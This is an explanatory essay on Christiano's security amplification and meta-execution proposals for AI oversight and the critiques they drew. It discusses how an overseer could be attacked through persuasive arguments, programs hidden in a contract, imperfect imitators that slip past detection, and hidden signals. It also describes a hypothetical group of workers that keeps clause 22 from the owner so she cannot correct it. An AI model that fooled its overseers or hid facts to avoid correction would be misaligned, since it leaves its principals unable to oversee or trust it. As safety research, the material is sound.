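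Christiano believed that people could find procedures at least slightly more abstract than consulting their intuition, and would trust them more. He considered this a largely empirical question. He thought the more likely failure was that people would be unable to evaluate arguments through meta-execution at all and would have to go back to reading them whole.

Even if the procedures work, they may not make the group harder to fool. To tell whether they do, Christiano needed a standard for when an argument is *unreasonably* convincing. If you learn that you will hear an argument, evaluate it correctly, and then believe X, you might as well believe X now. But if you learn that you will sign the contract because a paragraph on page 31 will make you hate your own company, that gives you no reason to sign. On Christiano's account, an evaluation has gone wrong if a person who fully understood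 how it worked would not think the argument should have persuaded them.

If an argument still looks convincing after the workers have broken its evaluation into steps, a single step may be at fault, because a worker answered "yes, #1 follows" under the influence of something unreasonably persuasive inside #1, #2 or #3. The group can deal with this by splitting the step further. Alternatively, every step may be an accurate report, and the reviewer may be wrong about whether the sequence should have been convincing. An attacker could then look for an argument that convinces the overseer and still seems rightly convincing when the overseer examines an abstract account of having been convinced, then an account of that examination, and so on through every level. Christiano called this a kind of fixed point.

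If a wrong argument of this sort exists, security cannot exceed the difficulty of finding it. If finding it takes a million hours, the middle column of the table above goes from 1,000 to 100,000 to one million and stays there, however many more steps the trainers add.

Christiano was not sure that this should count as a failure. He found it very hard to construct a plausible example of a plainly wrong argument with this property, and he thought an argument that survives every level is probably convincing for reasons the person endorses.

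Examples are easier to find if the overseer holds a mistaken general rule. Suppose the company has had three bad deliveries in a row, purely by chance, and the overseer believes that luck evens out in the short run. The supplier argues that a fourth bad delivery is now unlikely, so unlimited liability is nothing to worry about. This convinces the overseer, even though the chance of a fourth bad delivery hasn't changed. The abstract account of the evaluation is "I concluded that #1 is unlikely because #1 has happened unusually often". The overseer approves of that too, since it applies the rule correctly, and reviewing the approval doesn't change the result.

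In Christiano's defence, a group with time to check might catch this mistake. A worker who lists all the possible results of four coin tosses will see that three heads are followed by a fourth half the time, and most people would then give up the rule. The argument passes at every level only if no reviewer thinks to ask for the calculation. But the reviewers are all copies of the person who was fooled to begin with, so they share the same blind spot, and even twenty reviews would hardly test the argument. The fixed point is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

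Christiano's suggestion is reasonable when the argument is about how much risk the company ought to accept, since the overseer's settled approval may be the best standard anyone has. But the question of how often deliveries go wrong has a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. For questions of that kind, a wrong argument that passes every review is an obstruction by Christiano's definition, and he gave no reason to expect that such arguments would be hard to find.

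### A broken intuition

Splitting a question into smaller ones has to stop somewhere. Christiano imagined questions that take twenty seconds to ask and that a person can answer only by intuition, without being able to explain why. Most of these answers may be right and a few wildly wrong. His example was a thought experiment about simulations and torture, which might make a person panic and give an irrational answer. An attacker could make the decision depend on exactly those few questions. In the contract case, the supplier might describe the consequences of refusing the deal so vividly that any copy considering the question "Is this risk acceptable?" immediately feels that it must be.

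The group can change how it uses the intuition even if nobody can look inside it. Christiano suggested asking the question in many random variants, so that a fault in one wording would not decide the result. Workers could examine the question abstractly for signs that intuition is unreliable there, and compare the person's reactions across similar cases. They could also treat the reaction as a piece of evidence. Christiano wrote that if a thought experiment leads the agent to conclude that doing something is extraordinarily important, that is compelling but not overwhelming evidence.

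How much a strong intuition counts as evidence depends on who chose the proposal. Suppose that one proposal in a thousand is extraordinarily important, and that 95 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest trigger a strong intuition that they are important. If a proposal came up in the ordinary way, a strong intuition raises the probability that it is important from 0.1 per cent to about 8.7 per cent. But an attacker picks proposals that trigger the intuition. If 95 per cent of the attacker's unimportant proposals trigger it too, the probability stays at 0.1 per cent. The group would have to estimate how far someone had selected the proposal for its effect, which is difficult if the attacker is cleverer than the group.

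Random variants have a similar limit. If five wordings in a hundred cause panic, the other 95 will outvote them, but if the subject itself causes panic, nearly all the variants will fail together, as the ten copies did when they read page 31. Christiano accepted that variants don't fix cases where the core intuition is at fault. For an intuition that passes all his checks and is still wrong, he repeated his answer about the fixed point, that it isn't clear on what grounds anyone would call it a vulnerability. He added that it was not obvious people should be comfortable with that.

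### What security amplification leaves out

The method is meant to remove only vulnerabilities that came from the human. A learning algorithm can introduce new ones, and a model may be unable to represent secure behavior even if the group demonstrates it perfectly. Christiano therefore hoped, at most, for agents as secure as the learning algorithms that produce them, and left the remaining faults to other research.

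He also excluded the use of security amplification to protect an overseer from the agent it is training. During distillation the overseer has to judge what the agent does, and the agent may produce outputs that mislead it, so distillation is safe only if the overseer already has some protection from the agent. Christiano called the task of giving the overseer enough information to judge well "informed oversight". Security amplification depends on informed oversight because it needs distillation to be practical. Without distillation, each step has to replace every member of the group with the entire previous group. If every group has 100 members, five steps need 100⁵, or ten billion, copies of the original agent for one answer.

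### Early trials and proposed tests

Christiano had tried meta-execution the previous summer as part of dwimmer, a project to automate some of the work of programming. He posted the code online with notes, paulfchristiano's *dwimmer*, that explain how a person at a keyboard plays the worker. The person types "view" to open something, "ask" to put a question to another process, and "reply" to answer the process that asked. The software stores the person's actions as a rule for answering that query. If a stored rule later gives a bad result, the command "correct" deletes it and prompts the person for a different action.

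Questions can contain other questions. In one example from the notes, the user asks for the sum of the squares of a list's two elements, 7 and the length of the word "hello". The answer is 49 + 25, or 74, and a worker who knows how to add up squares doesn't need to know that anyone had to count letters. According to the notes, the software is a rough prototype, and almost nothing will work for a new user because all the information about how to answer questions is in a separate database.

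The experience made Christiano significantly more optimistic about his claims for meta-execution, though he remained ambivalent about whether dwimmer was a practical way to automate programming in the short term. His account is an impression of his own software, without success rates or comparisons. It is also much better evidence about splitting up tasks than about security, because a programmer who asks for a sum of squares is not trying to harm whoever answers.

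He thought that others could test the claims about security without waiting for powerful AI, because people can play the workers. One test would compare judging arguments or making decisions directly with doing so through meta-execution, to find out whether meta-execution is at least as accurate. In the other, the experimenters would pick a simple idea and see whether people could make decisions through meta-execution without any of them encountering it, even when an adversary wrote the inputs. Success in the second test would be good evidence about magic phrases but weaker evidence about compelling arguments, because a group cannot judge an argument while avoiding everything it claims.

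## Early 2018, limiting how much the overseer may read

In 2016 Christiano could explain why an attack on a group might be harder to find than an attack on one person, but he could not measure the difference. In early 2018, in his post on universality and security amplification, he tried giving every question a complexity, k, and asking how complex the simplest attack has to be. His argument runs as follows:

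1. People can split any question more complex than some level k⁰ in such a way that nobody reads anything as complex as the question itself.
2. The remaining questions are too simple to split, and all of them are safe. So the simplest attack on one person has a complexity, kᴬ, that is greater than k⁰.
3. A group behaves corrigibly as long as every member does.
4. To make the group fail, an attacker has to get a message of complexity kᴬ or more in front of some member. Every message is simpler than the question it came from, so the original question has to be more complex than kᴬ.
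5. The members of a new group can themselves be groups, so the simplest attack becomes more complex with every repetition.

Christiano hoped that after enough repetitions, no attack would be simple enough for anyone to find. The first three statements are assumptions. He considered the third an important open question because a group can misbehave even when all its members mean well.

### Measuring the complexity of a question

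Christiano imagined someone asking him to pick a question at random. He would consider every strategy for doing so that isn't actively malicious, choose one at random, and follow it. He might type a random string, ask about something in his own life, or sort all possible questions into a hierarchy and toss coins to move down it. Half the time he would pick a random question and then pick one of the subquestions that come up in answering it.

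The probability that this whole procedure produces the question Q is µ(Q), and the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is measured in bits. A question that Christiano would pick one time in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits, and one he would pick one time in a million has about 20. Each extra bit doubles the average number of random questions someone has to draw to get Q.

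Adding bits therefore multiplies the difficulty for an attacker who draws questions at random, as Christiano had wanted in 2016. If every split removes at least 3 bits, each repetition adds at least 3 bits to the simplest attack, so the attacker needs at least eight times as many draws. But the splits have to keep removing some minimum amount. If the first repetition adds 1 bit, the second half a bit, the third a quarter and so on, the total gain never exceeds 2 bits, so the attack never becomes more than four times as hard to find.

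Christiano extended the measure to questions whose wording is partly random. The complexity of a distribution η over questions is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all questions Q. Suppose the supplier's lawyer chooses with equal probability among 1,000 wordings, each of which has a µ of one in a billion. A single wording has a complexity of about 30 bits, but the distribution has a complexity of only about 20 bits, because η is a million times µ for each wording. Christiano also suggested a version that ignores a small fraction ε of the distribution, so that one extremely rare wording does not determine the complexity of the whole distribution.

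### When a subquestion is simpler than its parent

Suppose that answering any question takes N subquestions, and that the subquestion Q′ comes up in answering Q₁, Q₂ and several others. The random procedure can reach Q′ through any of these parents. It looks for a subquestion half the time, starts from the parent Qi with probability µ(Qi), and then picks Q′ from among the N subquestions with probability 1/N. Adding up the parents gives

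µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qi) / 2N

The left side is larger because other strategies might also produce Q′.

Q′ is simpler than its parent Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The inequality guarantees this when µ(Q) makes up no more than 1/(2N) of the sum over all the parents. In other words, someone who sees only the subquestion Q′ should have at most one chance in 2N of guessing which question it came from. If N is 16, that is one chance in 32, or 2⁵, so the subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent.

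Christiano's example is a question about when some event happened. It might come up in deciding whether the event helped cause the Great Depression or resulted from the Spanish flu, among many other possibilities. Similarly, "Does #1 set a limit on #2?" could come from thousands of contracts, but a subquestion that quotes clause 22 in full and names both companies could come from only one. For the latter, the inequality guarantees only that µ(Q′) is more than 1/32 of µ(Q), so the subquestion might be up to 5 bits *more* complex than its parent.

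Leaving out 5 bits only breaks even. To be sure of a subquestion 3 bits simpler than its parent, the worker has to leave out 8. Splitting a question into more subquestions raises the requirement. With 1,000 subquestions per question, the break-even point is about 11 bits. Christiano expected the real situation to be better than the inequality implies. Many subquestions are ordinary questions that people ask anyway, so they are simple whichever parent they come from. An attacker who words questions at random also effectively adds to the number of possible parents.

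### What the definition lacks

Christiano wrote that there was "no way" this was the right definition and expected that someone could do better. He thought an important ingredient would be a way of splitting questions that makes the graph from subquestions to questions a *small-set expander*, in which any small set of subquestions leads back to a much larger set of parent questions.

Counting the links shows why that would help. Suppose 1,000 equally likely questions have 16 subquestions each, for 16,000 links in total. If each subquestion needs at least 32 parents, there can be at most 500 different subquestions. So the number of different questions has to fall by at least half at each level of splitting. If it falls by exactly half, it takes 73 levels to get from 10³⁰ to 10⁸.

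If 1,000 strange questions come up only in answering one another, they still have 16,000 links, but these lead back to the same 1,000 questions, so each has only 16 parents on average. The inequality then gives no assurance that splitting makes anything simpler. For example, the lawyer might write a contract with forty invented terms defined in terms of one another, and the workers could keep asking about those terms at every level. An expander has no closed sets of questions like this, but Christiano did not show that meta-execution, or any other method of splitting, produces an expander.

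µ is also impossible to calculate in practice, since it depends on every harmless strategy that one person could think of. People can only approximate it by writing questions.

### What a clean test would establish

Christiano's estimates for the second premise were about a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who had been briefed on every danger anyone could think of. He felt pretty safe assuming that 10⁸ questions (about 27 bits) would contain no attack, and pretty unsafe assuming the same of numbers like 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He didn't know where between those numbers attacks would begin to appear.

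The lower number is about what he thought his proposed red team, the ten people looking for attacks on the overseer, could check in a year. They would write only two million questions, or 200,000 per person, so to reach that number, each question aimed at the overseer's weak points has to be worth 50 random ones. He guessed that each would be worth 10 to 1,000, which would make the team's work equivalent to checking 20 million to two billion random questions. Even at 50, the team would need 10²² years to check the equivalent of 10³⁰ questions.

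Finding no attack in 100 million random draws would still be good evidence that every attack has a complexity of about 25 bits or more. If some attack had a µ of at least 3 in 100 million, that many draws would include it at least 95 per cent of the time. Without the guessed factor of 50, finding no attack in two million draws would support a minimum of only about 19 bits.

### From random questions to a deliberate attacker

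An attack with a µ of one in a trillion has a complexity of about 40 bits, which does not protect an overseer who reads whatever arrives. A hundred million random draws would miss the attack 99.99 per cent of the time, but a lawyer who knows the overseer well might write it in an afternoon. Complexity measures how much selection someone needs when starting from random, harmless questions, and the lawyer's knowledge of the overseer can supply that selection.

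Christiano's argument applies even to a skilled attacker, though. If the workers read only messages below 25 bits, and none of those messages is an attack, then the lawyer has no attack to find, however skilled. To that extent, a random test does provide evidence about deliberate attacks.

The hard part is making sure the workers read only simple messages. The inequality has to hold for the worst possible contract, and we can learn little about that one from a typical contract. The lawyer will look for wording that carries over into every subquestion, so that each subquestion could have come from only one parent question. The test also has gaps. Ten people share many habits and may all overlook the same kind of question. If an attack works on only one reading in ten, the team needs about ten times as many draws to notice it.

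It would be more direct to fix a list of permitted messages and stop the overseer from reading anything else.

### High and low bandwidth

William Saunders thought that readers of Christiano's posts could form two quite different ideas of the overseer. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) calls them high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day for each task. This person can receive any request in ordinary language and reads as much of the material as time allows. The main requirement is that they are trying to help. The copy who reads page 31 of the supply contract is a high-bandwidth overseer.

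A low-bandwidth overseer may read only messages from a finite set. It can pass on anything else, but only unopened. The limit covers both the original question and the answers from other copies. Covering the answers matters because the inequality above applies only to subquestions, and the answer to a simple subquestion like "What does clause 22 say?" might be the lawyer's paragraph.

Saunders took Christiano's 10⁸ and 10³⁰ as sizes for this set. At Christiano's rate of one message every 30 seconds, 500 people could check all 10⁸ messages in about a year, without sampling. Checking 10³⁰ messages would take one person 5 × 10²⁴ years.

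The same procedure could also replace the overseer with a lookup table. Experimenters show the person every message in the set, record the responses in the table, and from then on look them up. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), a critical reply to Christiano, suggested that if the person's answers vary, the experimenters can show each message several times and record how often each answer occurs. At 100 bytes per response, a table for 10⁸ messages takes up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that many copies of such a table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it.

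In the discussion under Dai's post, Christiano gave an example of a possible entry. Given a question about facts that relate humans, age and the ocean, a person might answer that young humans do not know how to swim in the ocean. The person has then contributed something useful after reading only a few words. Christiano admitted that real cases would be much more complicated.

Christiano described the restricted person as an impoverished overseer who could respond only to the billion most common questions. "Universality" in the title refers to whether enough copies of this overseer, consulting one another, could become arbitrarily capable or would get stuck at some level. If they don't get stuck, the table is a small core from which all further reasoning can be built. He thought that if amplification worked well, it was about equally likely to use a core that researchers had written down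 and understood or a messy one learned from people.

Dai asked why people would still be needed if they were so restricted that they acted as "human transistors", since the designers could write the algorithm directly and run it on a computer. Christiano replied that a correct algorithm might be far too slow to run, and that iterated amplification could train a fast model to approximate it. He added that even people limited to small inputs can express much more than hand-written code can. He considered the speed advantage more important, but Dai pointed out that it doesn't require a human overseer.

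Saunders suggested in the same discussion that another advantage is that overseers can prepare for as long as they like, because the limit applies only to what they read while they work. Researchers could train them in AI safety, write a manual on what goes wrong when people break questions into small pieces, and have a red team look for mistakes before the overseers start. If an expert spent 15 minutes on each response, a table for 10⁸ messages would take about 15,000 person-years. That is expensive but not absurd for something people have to build only once.

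### How much text fits

Saunders converted the two set sizes into familiar units to show how little a low-bandwidth overseer reads. A message from a set of 10⁸ carries at most 26.6 bits of information, and one from a set of 10³⁰ carries at most 99.7. Dividing these figures by the information in one pixel, letter or word gives the amounts below.

| Kind of input | Bits per unit | Units at 10⁸ | Units at 10³⁰ | Saunders's range |
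|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels with 16 shades of grey | 4 | 6.6 | 24.9 | 6 to 24 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 4.7 | 5.7 | 21.2 | 5 to 20 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 13.3 | 2 | 7.5 | 2 to 7 |
| Words as frequent as in English, ignoring context | 11.8 | 2.2 | 8.4 | 10 to 38 |

The first three rows agree with Saunders's ranges, apart from one letter, but the last does not. A range of 10 to 38 words implies about 2.6 bits a word, equivalent to choosing each word from six equally likely ones. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated from word frequencies that an English word carries 11.82 bits, which he converted to 2.62 bits a letter. Dividing 26.6 and 99.7 bits by 2.62 gives 10 and 38, so Saunders's last range is probably in letters, not words.

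The last row doesn't fully account for how predictable context makes English. At about one bit per letter, roughly what Shannon found when he had people guess the next letter, between 5 and 20 words fit. By either estimate, the overseer reads much less than Saunders's range suggests. At the lower limit, even "What will the company have to pay?" is probably too long.

These conversions assume that the set includes every possible text of a given length, but the designers may choose any 10⁸ messages they like. "Does #1 follow from #2 and #3?" is a single message however long the three hidden parts are, and the overseer can use it for any argument. A set of carefully chosen templates could therefore let the overseer do much more than a set of arbitrary two-word phrases. But the designers would have to choose well, because the overseer cannot read any message they leave out.

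### What each kind of overseer costs

Saunders saw several reasons to be optimistic about high-bandwidth oversight. The overseers think like people, so they bring common sense about human motives, and their solutions should be easier to understand and less likely to contain strange surprises. Researchers could try a version of it immediately. They could also leave some hard philosophical problems, such as which decision theory is right, to the overseers' judgement, at least as long as odd cases don't come up. However, he noted that a corrupted copy can pass the corruption on to others, and that this risk grows with the number of copies and with an adversary's efforts.

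Low-bandwidth oversight is a response to that problem, and Christiano claimed that it could keep up with any learning algorithm as the algorithm became more capable. But Saunders thought it required researchers to solve much harder problems in advance. They would have to find safe and effective ways to split tasks into tiny pieces, and define corrigibility precisely enough to check those methods against it. They would also need an explicit procedure for settling philosophical questions, since a table has no judgement. Saunders saw one advantage in this, which was that such a procedure might be easier to write than the answers themselves. The overseer would also lose any skills that people can use only when they see the whole task. As Saunders described it, people would first work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would then learn from that.

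Saunders warned that it is easy to mix up the evidence for the two versions. Someone might imagine competent people with a day to think, find the scheme plausible, and then become more confident because Christiano believed in it too. But Christiano considered the low-bandwidth version most likely to work, and Saunders was more nervous about the approach after drawing the distinction. The confusion predates Christiano's proposal of security amplification. In the discussion under Dai's post, a participant recalled describing the assistant to Christiano in March 2016, seven months before that proposal, as something like a person with a day to think. Christiano had not objected.

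High-bandwidth experiments could still be useful for the low-bandwidth version. An overseer who may read anything can choose to read only short messages, so Saunders argued that if high-bandwidth oversight cannot solve a problem, low-bandwidth oversight cannot either. He also reported that Christiano saw another possible way to secure the high-bandwidth version, by training the final model to behave acceptably even on the worst inputs, although its overseer remained vulnerable.

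A reader of Saunders's post proposed combining high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight. A high-bandwidth group would write the table, or act as the low-bandwidth overseer itself, in case unaided people weren't clever enough for either job. Another reader objected that a group corrupted by some input might hide that input in the table, where it could corrupt the people checking the work. The reply was that a tree of 10²⁰ copies might be very likely to fail while a tree of 10¹⁵ was not, and that the smaller tree might be enough to write a good table.

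If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of a random lapse, the smaller tree contains about a billion lapses. For the tree to have a 90 per cent chance of containing none, each copy's chance of a lapse has to be about one in 10¹⁶. For attacks, the number of copies matters less than what the group reads. If a group writes the table without seeing anything from the supplier, the lawyer has no direct way to attack the group, but it could still come across a harmful argument in its own reasoning.

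## 2018 to 2022, safe individuals and an unsafe group

In March 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to AI safety was doomed. He already knew of many possible problems, so another one would be of limited use. He most wanted entries that described a problem, tried the natural fixes and showed that they all fail. He didn't expect a mathematical proof to convince anyone by itself, since too much depends on how the prover formalizes the problem. He welcomed entries involving strange situations and adversaries, because he hoped for a method that would work even under extremely pessimistic assumptions.

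Christiano divided the money among three people. Wei Dai received $5,000 for his post on learning corrigibility in small pieces and the discussion around it. Eric Langlois received $3,000 for a single point, made in a comment, about why security amplification may be harder than it looks. Saunders received $2,000 for explaining the low-bandwidth overseer, which Christiano considered a clarification rather than a new objection.

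Langlois's point bears on whether a group of corrigible members is itself corrigible, an open question from the post on universality and security amplification. If such a group isn't corrigible, checking every message a worker might read does not make the group safe.

### A program inside the contract

A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and rewrites one symbol at a time, and a short table of rules. With enough tape and time, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Langlois noticed that meta-execution already contains the parts for one. One reference can stand for the contents of the tape and another for the position of the head. A worker sees something like "The machine is in state #1 and reads #2. What does rule #3 tell it to do?" and can look up the answer and reply without knowing what the machine is computing.

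Langlois acknowledged that the framework permits this but that not every group of workers would necessarily do it. But he thought that any group able to answer general questions could probably also run arbitrary programs. Systems often turn out to be programmable by accident, and attackers have used this to make ordinary software do things its developers never programmed it to do.

Suppose the supplier's lawyer replaces the persuasive paragraph with a schedule of price adjustments. It has 300 numbered lines, each an instruction to look up a figure, change it and go to another line. The workers want to know the fee, so they follow the schedule, one line each. One of them sees "Add #1 to #2 and continue at line #3" and does so. The schedule is a program, and its final output is a recommendation to sign, spelled out letter by letter. If a worker passes this text up as the group's own conclusion,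 the company signs. Every worker was trying to help, and a red team testing each line separately would have found nothing wrong.

The weak point in this story is the last step, because a person with pencil and paper can carry out a program without believing the result. A worker can truthfully report that the schedule produces the words "sign the contract", and that report should alarm the company. The attack works only if somebody treats material from the contract as an instruction or as a finding of the group. Langlois gave good reasons to expect that a capable group could run the lawyer's program, but he didn't give an example of an input that also takes over the group's answer. Careful workers might prevent this by labeling everything that came from the contract and keeping the label through every later step, though programmers who try to do the same with data from strangers often make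 mistakes.

The argument also does not show that anyone could find such an input, and by security Christiano meant the difficulty of finding one. The lawyer has to predict how the workers will respond to about 300 messages in a row. If each prediction is right 95 per cent of the time, the whole program runs as planned about once in five million attempts. At 99.9 per cent, it runs as planned about 74 per cent of the time. Christiano's remedy for the magic phrase, having workers choose their words partly at random, helps little here because a worker asked to add two numbers has only one right answer to give. Workers who are reliable enough at small steps to make the group useful are therefore also predictable enough for an outsider to program the group.

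Langlois noted that limiting the total work does not solve the problem either. Three hundred steps use almost none of a budget of a billion operations.

Saunders added a point that Langlois included with his own. The designers might have to accept that the group can run arbitrary programs, and hope that harmful inputs are hard to find or seldom work. Small messages then have a drawback. Someone who read all 300 lines might wonder why a fee schedule produces letters of the alphabet, but a worker who sees one line has no reason to. Limiting what each worker sees protects them from the contract, but it also makes it harder for the group to notice what the contract is doing. The group could ask some workers to find out what the schedule does as a whole. But running a program is often the quickest way to learn what it does, so these workers would sometimes have to reject a schedule only because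 they couldn't understand it, and some of the schedules they rejected would be harmless.

Christiano called the argument an intuition pump, which seems fair. It undermines the assumption that small messages alone keep the group safe, but it doesn't show that the group is insecure.

### A bureaucracy nobody understands

*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018), which includes Christiano's replies between its paragraphs, questions the same assumption with a different argument, based on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, well enough that the room can hold a conversation. Searle argued that the room doesn't understand Chinese because the person in it doesn't. Yudkowsky thought the room could understand Chinese, but that if it ordered dinner,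 the person inside would have no influence on the order. By the same reasoning, the good intentions of the people inside a system do not necessarily affect the system's decisions.

Yudkowsky had asked what a large group would look like in practice, and Christiano had described people who each live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, though none of them has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps not unfair.

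Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on fairly advanced calculus. Suppose each member of the group starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. Yudkowsky doubted that such a group could invent the method unless its members were operating a machine whose reasoning they couldn't follow. In that case, they couldn't tell whether the machine was using the method for good or ill. Permission to depart from the rules wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when to do so.

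Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system of aligned neurons is aligned. In his view, a system becomes misaligned because something in it is optimizing for the wrong result, and that optimization must have a cause. He planned to start with weak agents that do no such optimization internally, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing it, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents can carry out a misaligned optimization together, "and then we're back to square one". He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can split up intellectual work, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where his and Yudkowsky's intuitions differed.

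He made much the same concession in the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, where he wrote that a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned. If he carries out a long computation by hand, the computation can be unaligned even though he is aligned. The two responses he saw were to require something stronger than alignment of each member or to change how the members work together.

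Both men therefore rejected the claim that a system made of good parts must itself be good. Christiano's replacement is more plausible, but it demands a lot of the workers, who must recognize a harmful optimization when each of them sees only a small part of it. Some years later, a reader asked why people rarely discussed security amplification any more. The reader had found only one passing mention of it or of meta-execution in three years. Someone replied, speaking only for themselves, that the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy from many well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

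### How exact the copies have to be

Yudkowsky was most interested in the possibility of exact imitation. If a company trains an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, the trainers can easily check that the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as sending hidden radio signals by switching the computer's memory on and off in a certain rhythm. An exact imitation of an honest programmer would avoid this problem, since it would write only what the programmer would write.

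If the imitation is inexact, its safety depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with a copy that behaves exactly like Christiano but is five IQ points less clever. If the only guarantee is that people can't tell the copy from a human, he thought the protection disappears, because the copy could add anything that people can't detect. He also argued that imitating someone perfectly is harder than outperforming them. A person is far cleverer than a pocket calculator, for example, but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could fully imitate a person would therefore be powerful and possibly dangerous before the scheme had made anything safe.

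He estimated what it would take to catch a dishonest imitator by comparing its predictions with real people. Suppose the group sends a quadrillion messages and the imitator needs to corrupt only a billion of them, or one in a million. It can then shift a millionth of its probability from honest messages to harmful ones. Every time the trainers check a real person's message, the dishonest imitator has given it a probability only 0.0001 per cent lower than an honest one would have. After n checks, the odds against the dishonest imitator have grown by a factor of

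1 / (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ e^(n / 1,000,000)

After a million checks, this factor is only 2.7. Reaching 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million checks. In Yudkowsky's version, a person has to think for a day for each check, so this would take one person about 19,000 years. If there are a million candidate imitators, some dishonest ones will get lucky, and he put the total at 14 million checks, perhaps for each kind of dishonest imitator. He wasn't sure of the calculation.

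Christiano guessed that a cleverer procedure could catch each bad predictor with a small, fixed number of checks, but he had become pessimistic about training many predictors and comparing them. More importantly, he agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said that his plan did not depend on it. He hoped that a smarter overseer with some view of the model's reasoning could recognize harmful side effects, and that other techniques could find the situations in which a model would probably behave badly. Imperfect copies would "mess up all over the place" without working against anyone. If somebody convinced him that either recognizing the side effects or finding those situations was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

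This answers the objection only by relying on two other unsolved problems, which Christiano had already placed outside security amplification. The copies' errors also might not stay small. One entrant for the prize argued that voting keeps each new model close to the behaviour of the current group, which may have moved away from the original person. If every round moves the group one unit in a random direction, it will typically be about ten units away after a hundred rounds, and a vote among copies that have all moved together won't reveal the drift. Christiano's picture of the ravine allows for drifting values, because a corrigible agent still accepts correction. The entrant's concern was that the agents' understanding of corrigibility drifts too, in which case corrigibility no longer keeps their values within fixed limits.

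### Two reasonable questions

So far these objections have concerned what might go wrong in principle. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders gave a concrete case, taken from Christiano's own writing, which needs no attacker and no lapse. A worker has to decide what action the user wants, and splits this into two questions:

1. What are the user's values?
2. What action is best according to these values?

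Honest workers may answer both of these harmless-sounding questions as well as they can and still produce a harmful plan. The answer to the first is only a rough model of the user, and answering the second means finding the action that scores highest on that model. Suppose the model of the company's owner puts too much weight on growth. The best action by those values may be to sign the supply contract and keep clause 22 out of the summary, because an owner who read the clause would call off the deal and the company would grow more slowly. The group has then produced a plan to keep the owner from correcting the group, even though each worker only answered the question that came in and none wanted to deceive her.

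Christiano agreed that the second question was a bad one to ask, even with a very good model of the user and only mild optimization. He did not object to using it to make predictions, such as which action the user would probably judge best. But to decide what to do, he wanted the workers to ask, "Given that my best guess about the user's values are {V}, what should ..."

Suppose, for example, that the group thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the owner would accept the risk in clause 22 for the sake of growth, and a 10 per cent chance that she would rather lose the deal. Signing is worth 10 if she would accept the risk and −200 if she would not. Not signing is worth 0. Asking her first lowers the value of the outcome by 1.

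| | If she accepts the risk (90%) | If she doesn't (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign now | 10 | −200 | −11 |
| Ask first, then do as she says | 9 | −1 | 8 |

Under the original question, V is the group's best guess, which is that she accepts the risk. Only the first column matters, so the group signs, because asking would only lose a point. Under the corrected question, V is a guess that may be wrong, so asking is clearly better.

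Dai had assumed that the original question already included this kind of uncertainty. Christiano answered that uncertainty was not enough, because the workers also have to represent the fact that V is supposed to be *the user's* values. If they have only a list of possible values with a probability for each, nothing in it connects the user's reply to which values are right, so they have no reason to ask her.

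Even with the corrected question, workers reasoning backwards from a goal to the steps that would achieve it may arrive at a step such as making sure that a meddlesome human can't stop them, and they have to recognize that step as bad. Christiano applied this caution even to trivial requests. If the user wants toast, the workers should ask for the fastest way to make it corrigibly, or ask for a method together with its advantages and drawbacks, but never just for the fastest way. He expected this to require a larger tree for the same quality of answer. He also said he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible.

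The example is the clearest evidence in this debate that safe individuals can make an unsafe group. The problem it shows is easy to fix once someone has noticed it. Overseers could be warned against the second question in a manual, and the designers of a low-bandwidth overseer could leave it off the list of permitted messages. But the same calculation might be spread over twenty questions, none of which looks like the one in the manual. Saunders and Dai were among Christiano's most careful readers, and both misunderstood the paragraph that contained the example. Dai guessed that more than 80 per cent of other readers had too. The paragraph may simply have been unclear, but overseers would have to make this distinction correctly many thousands of times, in much less familiar cases.

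### Mistakes in the splitting

Dai also thought that meta-execution would introduce flaws of its own, even for a low-bandwidth overseer, because breaking a task into subtasks is a lot like programming, and programmers make mistakes. He raised this in a discussion of whether a model trained by reinforcement learning might exploit a security flaw in its overseer. Such a model could learn to exploit a mistake that does little harm on ordinary questions.

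For example, one worker asks whether the contract limits what the company could owe, and learns that the limit is $50,000. Another asks whether the contract renews automatically, and learns that it does. Neither asks whether the limit still applies after renewal, so a lawyer who knows how the group usually splits contracts can write a limit that expires after the first year. The group then gives wrong advice, even though every answer in the tree is correct and nobody read anything persuasive.

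Dai saw a connection with the learning faults that Christiano had left to other research, but a bad split isn't quite a learning fault. The fault is in the procedure that people wrote or demonstrated, so a model that learned the procedure perfectly would have the same fault. Taking a vote among copies won't reveal it if they all split contracts in the same way. More workers could help if they tried different splits and compared the results, but someone would still have to think of the split that matters.

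### Messages that copy themselves

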